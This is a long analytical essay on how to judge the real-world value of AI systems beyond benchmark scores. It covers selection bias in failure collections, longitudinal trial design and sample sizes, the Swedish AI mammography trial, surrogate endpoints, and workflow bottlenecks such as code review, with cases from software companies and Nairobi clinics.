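US health systems used a program to pick patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Among people with the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of automatic enrolments from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program would have scored well on a benchmark of cost prediction, and a harder version of that benchmark would not have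 revealed the bias.

Temporal collapse means mistaking good performance now for a lasting gain. The mental-health chatbot Woebot, for example, reduced symptoms within two to three weeks, but systematic reviews of such chatbots found only weak and inconsistent evidence of longer-term benefit.

A good average can hide bad results for some people or places, a problem called distributional concealment. Suppose one assistant writes 95% of ordinary letters well but only 45% of letters for transplant patients, who make up a tenth of the total. Its average is 90%. A rival that writes 88% of letters well for both groups has a lower average and may be the worse choice for the hospital as a whole, but it is clearly the better choice for the transplant ward.

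This classification is more useful than the count, which Mondal and Bhardwaj give as 28 in some places, 25 in another and 24 in a third. Their table lists 28 cases, but the three categories cover only 20 of them, with one case in two categories. The eight unclassified cases include the Epic sepsis alarm, which they discuss prominently.

Their paper's title refers to generative AI, but at least ten of its cases concern something else, including heart-monitor alarms, a program that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, and a 2011 study of tutoring software. Another case is a set of psychology experiments on memory, from which they infer that AI summaries could plausibly weaken learning. The covid models are also among the cases, so the two papers' collections overlap.

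Mondal and Bhardwaj report that about 40% of the code that GitHub Copilot generated had security flaws. The figure comes from a 2021 study by Hammond Pearce and colleagues, who chose programming situations in which such flaws are likely, so the rate in everyday code could be much lower. Coding models have also changed greatly since then.

Older systems can still illustrate a general mistake, such as confusing cost with need, but they can't show how often today's scores are misleading.

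### Why collected failures cannot give a rate

Even if all 28 cases were flawless evidence of failure, they would not show how often highly rated systems fail, because the list leaves out the total number of deployments. Twenty-eight failures would be 70% of 40 deployments but only 0.7% of 4,000.

A failure rate for highly rated systems would still not settle premise 4, because the hospital needs to know whether it would do better to ignore the score. Imagine a full record of 200 deployments:

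| | Disappointed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| High benchmark score | 30 | 70 |
| Low benchmark score | 60 | 40 |

If 30 of 100 high-scoring systems disappoint in use, compared with 60 of 100 low-scoring ones, choosing a high scorer halves the risk of disappointment. A researcher who looked only for high scorers that disappointed would find 30 examples and could write an alarming paper about them. Those examples can't show whether the score is useful, because the researcher would find the same 30 if only 30 of the low scorers disappointed and the score made no difference to the risk.

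Self-driving cars have a well-documented version of this problem. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that US crash reports help regulators notice incidents but can't be used to rank companies, because a company that drives more miles has more chances to crash. A company with 20 crashes in ten million miles has twice as many crashes as one with ten in a million miles, but a fifth of the crash rate. Even crash rates per mile aren't comparable if one company drives on quiet, dry roads and another in city traffic, or if one records minor bumps that the other never hears about. Lin and colleagues consider a study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars stronger evidence, because it compared their crash rates with those of human drivers. But Waymo supplied the data and took part in the analysis, so they want outsiders to repeat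 it where possible.

Hospital software has no measure of use comparable to miles driven for vehicles. Wynants told MIT Technology Review that some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with AI suppliers, and that doctors sometimes weren't allowed to say which programs they used. Suppliers publicise their successes, and the failures that become public are unrepresentative. The press reports on a chatbot that swears at a customer, but not on one that wastes two minutes of every user's time.

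To test premise 4, researchers would have to start before anyone knew the results. They would list planned deployments, record each system's benchmark scores, and decide how to measure value. They would then follow all the deployments, including any that people abandoned. Ideally they would also assign systems to wards at random, because a well-run hospital may both buy the highest-scoring assistant and make better use of it.

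The sample would also need systems with low scores. If hospitals buy only from the top of the rankings, the scores in the study will hardly vary, and even a good predictor will look weak. When the correlation between score and value is *r* across the whole market, and the scores of the systems in the study vary *u* times as much as those in the market, the study should find a correlation of about

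*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If *r* = 0.6 and *u* = 0.3, *r*′ is only 0.22. A benchmark could therefore be good for cutting ten suppliers to three but nearly useless for choosing among those three.

Critics of benchmarks already accept that scores have some predictive value. Mondal and Bhardwaj call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of usefulness wherever a system's use has serious consequences. If good performance is necessary, a low score predicts failure in use.

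The measures that critics prefer should also be tested for whether they predict value in use. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues write that scores on TrAAIT, a questionnaire about clinicians' trust, directly predict adoption in practice. The TrAAIT study related trust to clinicians' willingness to adopt a tool, which does not show that the tool does any good. Hospitals currently have no better proof that trust scores predict value than that accuracy scores do.

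### Slow organisations as a rival explanation

If the full sample existed and showed that highly rated systems often bring little benefit, one explanation would be that the scores overstate what the systems can do. Another would be that the systems can do everything their scores suggest, but the organisations using them have not changed enough to benefit.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on human and organisational change than on capability. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether drug testing could be made faster, and criticise people who only point out the bottleneck.

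*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, places AI alongside electricity and the internet. The economist Paul David argued in 1990 that electric motors did little for American factories for decades because owners first used them to drive machinery laid out for steam. Large gains came after factories were rebuilt around the motors. Even an accurate benchmark of motors in 1900 could not have predicted when those gains would arrive.

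To a hospital deciding today, the two explanations may look the same, since in both cases a high-scoring assistant provides little value, but they call for different responses. If the score overstates the assistant's ability, the hospital should test more thoroughly and perhaps buy something else. If the hospital's own routines limit the assistant's usefulness, a better test will only confirm that the assistant works, and the hospital should change the routines.

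An experiment could separate the two by varying the assistant and the routine independently. Some wards would keep their present way of writing letters. Others would redesign it, for example by having a pharmacist settle the list of drugs before the assistant starts. Within each group, half the wards would get a high-scoring assistant and half a low-scoring one. The minutes saved per letter might then look like this:

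| | Present routine | Redesigned routine |
|---|---|---|
| **If routines are the bottleneck** | | |
| Low-scoring assistant | 1 | 3 |
| High-scoring assistant | 1 | 8 |
| **If the score is a poor guide** | | |
| Low-scoring assistant | 1 | 4 |
| High-scoring assistant | 1 | 4 |

The left-hand column is identical in both cases, so a study of wards that have changed nothing can't distinguish them. Waiting could also help to distinguish them. If routines are the problem, an unchanged assistant should become more valuable as the hospital adapts to it, but adaptation can't supply an ability the assistant lacks.

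No one has run this experiment, but some existing evidence favours one explanation or the other. Epoch could see that a chart was cluttered and that an experiment was set up wrongly without reorganising anything, so slow organisational change can't explain those failures. Hong and colleagues suggest that work of this quality may be one reason why AI's economic effects lag behind its scores. The Thai eye clinics, by contrast, fit the organisational explanation, since the referral rule caused many of the problems. If programmers write far more code with AI but release little more software, either explanation is possible, since the code may be poor or its reviewers may be overloaded.

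Besides organisational change, Kapoor and colleagues point to a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Since most benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, this view is close to that of the benchmarks' critics.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the claim being defended. Merali's experiments are fair grounds for expecting better models to make people more productive. A hospital can reasonably use scores to rule out the weakest assistants, but it has little reason to trust a two-point lead. A company that says its agent will raise productivity by 20% needs to have measured productivity, because scores are least reliable for predicting the size of a gain.

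## Longitudinal measurement: following systems and users over time

A company that measures productivity once, a month after installing an agent, learns how people work while the tool is new. Suppose two hospitals each find that an assistant saves four minutes a letter in its sixth month. In the first, the saving has grown from one minute as doctors learned which drafts to trust, and it will reach seven by the end of the year. In the second, it has shrunk from seven minutes because the drafts have been getting worse, and it will fall to one by the end of the year. The first hospital should keep the assistant and the second should probably cancel it, but their sixth-month measurements are the same.

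Longitudinal measurement, repeated over weeks, months or years, can reveal trends like these, as well as outcomes that appear slowly, such as a cancer that a scan missed. It doesn't identify the cause of a trend. Junior doctors, for example, tend to get faster with experience whether or not they have an assistant. In the Freiburg study, even those who didn't keep using an assistant gained 2.6 words a minute.

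### Help in the moment and lasting change

Mondal and Bhardwaj define utility as capability after minus capability before. The choice of "before" determines whether the formula measures lasting change or help in the moment. A worked example shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose reviewers score junior doctors' letters out of 100 on two similar sets of wards, and only one set gets the assistant.

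| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wards with the assistant, letters written unaided | 60 | 55 |
| Wards with the assistant, letters written with it | – | 80 |
| Wards without the assistant | 60 | 70 |

The assistant's immediate benefit is 80 − 55, or 25 points. To measure the lasting change, the hospital has to compare the scores of unaided letters at both dates, which fell by 5 points. The real loss is larger, because doctors without the assistant improved by 10 points over the same year through ordinary practice, leaving the assistant's users 15 points behind them.

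The 25-point figure is also misleading. If these doctors had never used the assistant, they would probably have reached 70, so it improved their letters by only 10 points. The other 15 points make up for skill they would otherwise have had. An evaluator who measures only immediate help will therefore rate an assistant more highly the more its users come to depend on it. Mondal and Bhardwaj call for comparisons between people working with and without AI, but their formula doesn't include a group that never used the system.

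They illustrate the formula with DevAssist, an imaginary coding assistant that a company is considering for 5,000 engineers. Its supplier reports that it solves 89% of benchmark problems and that engineers complete work 32% faster with it. Its utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. These figures are all hypothetical, so they show how one tool could help some staff and harm others but are not evidence that coding assistants do so.

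### Planning a study of the hospital's assistant

The hospital should choose its outcomes before it installs anything. It might count the serious mistakes in signed letters and the minutes doctors spend on each letter. It needs both measures because people may do the job to a different standard when they have AI. Some programmers in METR's second trial said the quality of their finished work differed between tasks with and without AI, so completion times alone were not a fair comparison.

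Mondal and Bhardwaj want organisations to register the outcomes, comparison and timetable before deployment, so that nobody can later substitute a more flattering measure. The definitions also have to stay the same. Lin and colleagues note that California has changed what developers of self-driving cars must report, which complicates comparisons between years. If the hospital widened its definition of a serious mistake in June, it could easily misread the resulting rise in recorded mistakes as a decline in the assistant's performance.

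The next step is to take a baseline before anyone uses the assistant. A single week is too short, since letters may get worse whenever a new group of junior doctors arrives. Several months of records would show how much the figures normally vary. To study skill, the hospital also needs samples of each doctor's unaided letters, which it has to collect before everyone has the assistant.

The hospital then needs a comparison group, ideally chosen at random. METR randomised individual tasks, which works for measuring speed but would not work for lasting skill, because a programmer who does half of their tasks with AI brings the resulting habits to the other half. The alternative is to randomise people or wards. METR points out that this would reduce the problem of programmers keeping certain tasks out of the trial, but would make it harder to recruit people willing to go without AI and to detect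 effects.

Staggered introduction may make a trial more acceptable, because every ward eventually gets the assistant and chance decides only the order. Suppose 12 wards start in groups of three, at the beginning of January, April, July and October. In May, six wards have the assistant and the other six are the comparison group. Analysts must account for the date, because more wards have the assistant later in the year, and any general improvement in the hospital would otherwise look like an effect of the assistant. The design also measures long-term effects poorly, because when the last wards start in October, the first have had the assistant for only nine months and no ward remains without it to compare them with.

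The hospital should fix the measurement dates in advance, for example at one, six and 12 months, so that nobody can report only the best month. It may also want extra checks after major changes. Experts disagree about how often to measure. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, one workshop participant asks, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

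Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the hospital tests for a decline every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the weekly results are independent. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recommends treating the monitoring of deployed AI as a problem of statistical uncertainty, for broadly similar reasons. The hospital could require stronger evidence each week, or treat a weekly alarm only as a reason to look more closely.

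Throughout the study, someone has to record and date every known change to the model, the software around it and the instructions doctors use. If letters get worse just after an update on all the wards that use the assistant, and stay the same on the wards that don't, the update is the likely cause. Without the record, this drop in quality could be mistaken for slow ageing.

Finally, the hospital has to account for doctors who stop using the assistant. Suppose 100 doctors receive it, and 60 keep using it and save five minutes a letter, while the other 40 stop and save nothing. If all 100 write the same number of letters, the average saving is three minutes, but a study that followed only the continuing users would report five. The standard solution is to compare the groups as originally assigned, whatever people did afterwards, and to keep measuring those who stopped. If doctors leave the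 hospital altogether, analysts can calculate the result under both optimistic and pessimistic assumptions about the missing figures to see whether the conclusion changes.

### How many people a study needs

Researchers often express an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ. If doctors' average times per letter have a standard deviation of ten minutes, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a saving of two minutes. Studies usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

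*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With *d* = 0.2, *n* is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 392. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

This assumes that each person is assigned separately. Doctors on the same ward share patients, habits and a senior doctor, so their results resemble each other, and a second doctor from one ward adds less information than a doctor from another. To allow for this when assigning whole teams, researchers multiply *n* by the design effect:

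design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the size of a team and *ρ* is the correlation between members of the same team. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The study now needs about 765 people, or 39 teams, in each group.

Making teams larger adds little information. Under these assumptions, a team of 20 provides as much information as about ten unrelated people, and a team of 100 only as much as 17. Adjusting for a baseline measurement helps more. If doctors' initial results have a correlation of 0.7 with their results a year later, this adjustment roughly halves the number needed when researchers assign individuals, from 392 to 200. If a fifth of participants will drop out before the final measurement, a study that needs 765 people in each group has to recruit about 956 per group.

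Few hospitals have 78 teams that write discharge letters, so several hospitals would have to run the same study together. Smaller studies can detect only large effects. A study with 11 doctors in one group and 16 in the other, as in Freiburg, and one average figure for each doctor would have 80% power only if the difference were at least about 1.1 standard deviations. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that an assistant makes no difference.

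Mondal and Bhardwaj concede that long studies are expensive, but argue that this expense should be weighed against the cost of the harm they prevent. That is a good reason to study a cancer-screening system for years, but a much weaker one for a tool that tidies meeting notes, because its mistakes do little harm and users can easily stop using it.

### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening that is a good model of a longitudinal study. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system highlighted suspicious areas and sorted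 the scans by risk, sending low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two.

The researchers could measure some effects almost immediately. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes interim results for the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and a later analysis found that AI increased cancer detection by 29% without increasing false positives.

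These early results could not show whether AI-supported screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. To find out, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, the trial's main outcome. These are cancers that screening fails to find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI | Statistically significant? |
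|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No (p = 0.41) |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes (p = 0.031) |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | No (p = 0.88) |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so ecancer goes beyond the evidence when it presents the 12% as an established reduction. The trial was designed to test whether screening with AI was at least not much worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit of 18% falls within that margin. This is a valuable finding because AI also greatly reduced the radiologists' work.

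Because the outcome is rare, proving a reduction of this size would take a far larger trial, even with perfect measurement. If the true rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000, a trial with the usual 80% power would need nearly 600,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as in the Swedish trial.

The researchers also had to wait to calculate sensitivity, even though it looks like an ordinary accuracy score, because on the day of the scan they didn't yet know which cancers screening had missed. Sensitivity can also rise when the number of missed cancers doesn't fall. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening and missed 82 that appeared later, compared with 262 and 93 in the control group. If the number of these later "interval" cancers had stayed at 93 with AI, sensitivity would still have risen, to 78.4%. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in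 the following two years. Some of the extra cancers might have been found in a later round of screening, and some might never have caused harm.

The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues report these differences descriptively, so they are encouraging but not conclusive. The trial also covered only one country, one type of scanner and fairly experienced radiologists. Kristina Lång, who led the research, wants to follow the same women through later screening rounds and study whether the system is cost-effective.

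### When the model changes before the study ends

The main objection to long studies is that the product will be out of date by the time the results arrive. In the Swedish trial, the full results came almost five years after the first woman entered. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara. Language models change even faster. METR's first trial measured the tools of early 2025, and a year later METR thought those tools no longer represented what programmers were using.

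One response is to study a way of using AI instead of a particular version of it. The Swedish trial tested a rule under which AI decides how many radiologists read each scan, with a minimum of one. A newer program could follow the same rule. Similarly, the hospital could assign some wards to use whatever version of the assistant the supplier currently offers, with a doctor editing every draft. This would suit a buyer better than freezing one version for the study, because the buyer will receive the updates anyway.

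A completed study also provides cases with known outcomes. The Swedish researchers now know which women developed cancer within two years, so they could run a new program on the stored scans and see which of the missed cancers it flags, without waiting another two years for outcomes. They would still have to guess how radiologists would react to the program's warnings.

US regulators already allow makers of medical devices to make planned changes to a product without a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a maker can submit a plan that sets out future changes and the performance the device must still achieve. The maker can then make those changes, provided the device stays safe and effective. This approach relies on the new version being used in much the same way as the old one.

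More capable models can change the practice being studied. Programmers told METR that they attempted different kinds of task once they had AI agents, and some worked on something else while an agent was busy. A study of programmers accepting suggested lines of code would reveal little about that way of working. Studying the practice therefore works well for screening, where the routine is stable, but less well for programming.

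Another response is to measure a surrogate endpoint instead of waiting for the final outcome. Correlation with that outcome is not enough to justify the substitution. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test for medical trials. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The last condition means that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome.

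The standard warning about surrogate measures comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. The irregular beats predicted death well in untreated patients, but they didn't capture the drugs' other effects on the heart.

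The number of edits doctors make to discharge letters could fail as a surrogate for mistakes in the same way. Automation bias would lead doctors to overlook some of the assistant's mistakes, and the edit count would not capture this effect.

Even the interval cancers in the Swedish trial are a surrogate, since the purpose of screening is to prevent deaths. Nobody can prove directly that a surrogate captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so medical researchers also look at whether treatments that improved the surrogate in earlier trials went on to improve the outcome. AI evaluation would need a similar collection of completed long-term studies. Researchers would also need to recheck a surrogate for AI when models change substantially or when developers start training models to score better on it.

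Mondal and Bhardwaj propose easy-to-run measures tailored to a particular kind of user and goal, such as junior programmers learning a skill, and want evaluators to validate them against results from real deployments. In their DevAssist example, which is also hypothetical, such a measure detects a problem three versions earlier than the benchmark does. They haven't tested any of the measures. The proposal is sensible, but the measures can save time only after someone has done the slow studies needed to validate them.

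The fastest response is to simulate the users. A language model can play a junior doctor or a programmer with a deadline, so evaluators can simulate months of use in a few days. In the DevAssist example, a simulator takes nine days to predict that junior engineers' unaided skill will fall by 23%. DevAssist is hypothetical, so no one has checked this forecast against people either.

Simulations can imitate some things about people quite well. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The resulting simulations reproduced people's answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But attitudes are fairly stable, and a long interview probably reveals many of them, so the result doesn't show that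 a model can predict how someone's abilities will change after a year of using an AI assistant.

The randomised trial of medical advice also tested language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict the failures that the researchers saw in people. A likely reason is that a language model describes its symptoms clearly and understands the reply, whereas real participants left out important details and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Testing with simulated users may therefore miss the problems that a study of human factors is supposed to find.

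Forecasting skill loss would be harder still. A language model simulating a junior doctor doesn't lose the ability to write discharge letters through lack of practice, so the evaluator would have to specify how quickly its performance should decline. Only studies of real doctors can supply that rate. Mondal and Bhardwaj accept much of this criticism, and say that simulators must first be calibrated with data from real deployments and must not be used alone to certify that a system is useful. Within those limits, simulations could help the hospital plan a study, for example by suggesting which misunderstandings to look for.

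### What officials ask for

Official work on monitoring deployed AI has so far described the problem more than it has prescribed a method. Rao and colleagues based their report on three workshops with over 250 participants and on 87 papers. They define monitoring as any measurement of a system after it goes into at least partial use. Their six categories include whether the system still works as intended and how people interact with it. The obstacles they list include the "overhead of longitudinal tracking" and the lack of reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with. One participant complained that getting approval for even a low-risk field study could take months. The report identifies gaps for others to fill and sets no requirements.

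The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. Its *Request For Public Comment*, open until December 2025, acknowledges that makers test many of these AI devices mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks for suggestions on how long to follow a device in use and what should trigger a closer look, but proposes no rules.

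In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a priority for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). In August 2026, the agency also issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten notes that makers of such devices may need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own version of it. This would help when a supplier changes the model without telling anyone.

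Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. It does not require them to compare users of a system with similar people who don't have it.

Without that comparison, monitoring can show that the hospital's letters have got worse since March, but not whether they would be better without the assistant. Mondal and Bhardwaj add that monitoring may reveal a failure without showing whether it comes from the model, the doctors' use of it or the ward's routine. A hospital introducing an assistant one ward at a time can get a comparison group at little extra cost by choosing the order of the wards at random and starting measurements before the first ward begins using it.

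## Workflow-level measurement: judging the whole chain of work

Even with a good comparison group, the hospital has to decide what to compare. It could measure how long doctors take to draft a letter, or it could follow each letter until the family doctor has a version to act on. The hospital is choosing its unit of analysis, which is what the evaluator records a result for. In workflow-level measurement, the unit is the whole chain of work, including human checking and handovers, rather than a single task.

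### One job, several verdicts

Suppose each report an office produces takes ten hours of staff time. An AI assistant halves the drafting time, but reviewers need an extra hour to check facts that a human drafter would already have checked.

| Step | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 4 | 2 |
| Review | 3 | 4 |
| Approval | 3 | 3 |
| Whole job | 10 | 9 |

An evaluation of drafting alone would report a saving of 50%, but the whole job takes only 10% less time. In general,

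saving on the whole job = *s* × *g* − *c*

where *s* is the task's share of the job, *g* is the share of the task's time that AI saves, and *c* is the work AI adds elsewhere, as a share of the original job. Here that is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.1. Even an assistant that drafted instantly and needed no extra checking could save only 40%, because six hours of review and approval would remain.

The office may not produce any more reports either. If a different person handles each step and works 40 hours a week, the drafter can finish ten reports a week without AI, while the reviewer and the approver could each handle 13. With AI, the drafter can finish 20, but the reviewer can handle only ten. The office still produces ten reports a week, and the drafter has half the week free. The office benefits only if it gives the drafter some of the reviewing or other useful work. If all three people could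 do every step, AI would raise weekly output from 12 reports to about 13.

### Aristidou's proposal

Angela Aristidou, a professor at University College London who studies how organisations use AI, set out a version of this approach in MIT Technology Review in March 2026. Under the proposal, known as human–AI, context-specific evaluation, evaluators would make four changes:

- judge teams and workflows instead of single tasks
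- follow them over a long period instead of testing once
- measure coordination and how easily people can detect errors, as well as speed and correctness
- trace the effects on work before and after the step that uses AI.

Aristidou's main example is radiology. Staff using highly rated software for reading scans needed extra time to interpret its output alongside their hospital's reporting standards and national regulations, so software that was fast in tests caused delays in practice.

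Two other cases show what evaluators could measure instead. A British hospital system looked at whether AI made diagnoses more accurate and also at how it affected coordination and deliberation in medical teams. Humanitarian organisations evaluated an AI system in real work for 18 months and recorded how easily staff could find and correct its errors.

Much of this rests on Aristidou's own fieldwork. The cases are good evidence that such problems occur and that organisations can look for them, but they don't show how common the delays are, or whether the hospital made better decisions because it had studied how its teams deliberated. Larger studies with published figures come from software development and primary care.

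### A company that doubled its code changes

Workflows at software companies are easy to study because the companies' systems record most of the steps. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the company's code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026.

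The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and was higher the more they had used it, reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, so it could have come from better models, from AI that reviews code, or from something unrelated to AI.

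The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two more conservative statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

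The extra code doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by handing review to software. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from 39% to 21%. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author.

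The count of merged pull requests showed none of this. It covers more of the workflow than a measure of coding speed, because a change has to pass review before it is merged. But the company relaxed its review while the count was rising, so merges in 2026 were not quite comparable to those in 2024. A hospital that counted approved letters would have the same problem if its senior doctors started approving them without reading them.

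Less human review may have done no harm. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These checks would detect a sudden collapse in quality but could miss faults that take a year to appear, or code that nobody at the company understands any more. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, one of its tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

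People also review AI-written code less often in open-source projects, at least on a simple count. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few people who submit many changes account for it.

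### From lines of code to released software

If later steps limit what AI can add, its effect should shrink from one stage of production to the next. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: software that completes a line as the programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

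| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An evaluator could report that AI raises a programmer's output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on which stage of the work they measure. After code is written, people still have to review the changes and decide which to release, and maintainers reject many changes that pass automated tests.

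Demirer and colleagues express the strength of this bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A value of zero would mean that the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. They estimate 0.25 for AI output and human effort, which is low. To see what this implies, suppose that code *X* and human review *H* contribute equally to finished software *Y*, and that each starts at 1. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

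*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)⁻¹ᐟ³

Doubling the code while review stays the same raises *Y* by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would put a limit on *Y* that better code-writing alone can't exceed. AI that could also review the code would raise that limit.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work. A release can contain one new feature or twenty, so 30% more releases could mean considerably more than 30% more software. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose, in which case counting lines exaggerates the gain at the first stage. Either effect would make the bottleneck look more severe than it is.

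To find out whether people used the new software, Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Overall, more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A larger share of them fail to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. Both explanations fit the data. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where AI could be saving a lot of work.

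### An AI adviser in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In February 2024, Penda gave the clinical officers AI Consult, a tool that comments on a patient's notes. In the first version, a clinician had to click a button to get advice.

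In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that use of the system rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians tended not to consult it when a case looked familiar, which saved time but meant that the system could not correct a clinician who was confident and wrong.

Penda therefore redesigned the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the notes. Green means the tool found no problem, yellow is optional advice, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied this version over 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to receive it. For the others, the tool recorded its warnings without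 showing them.

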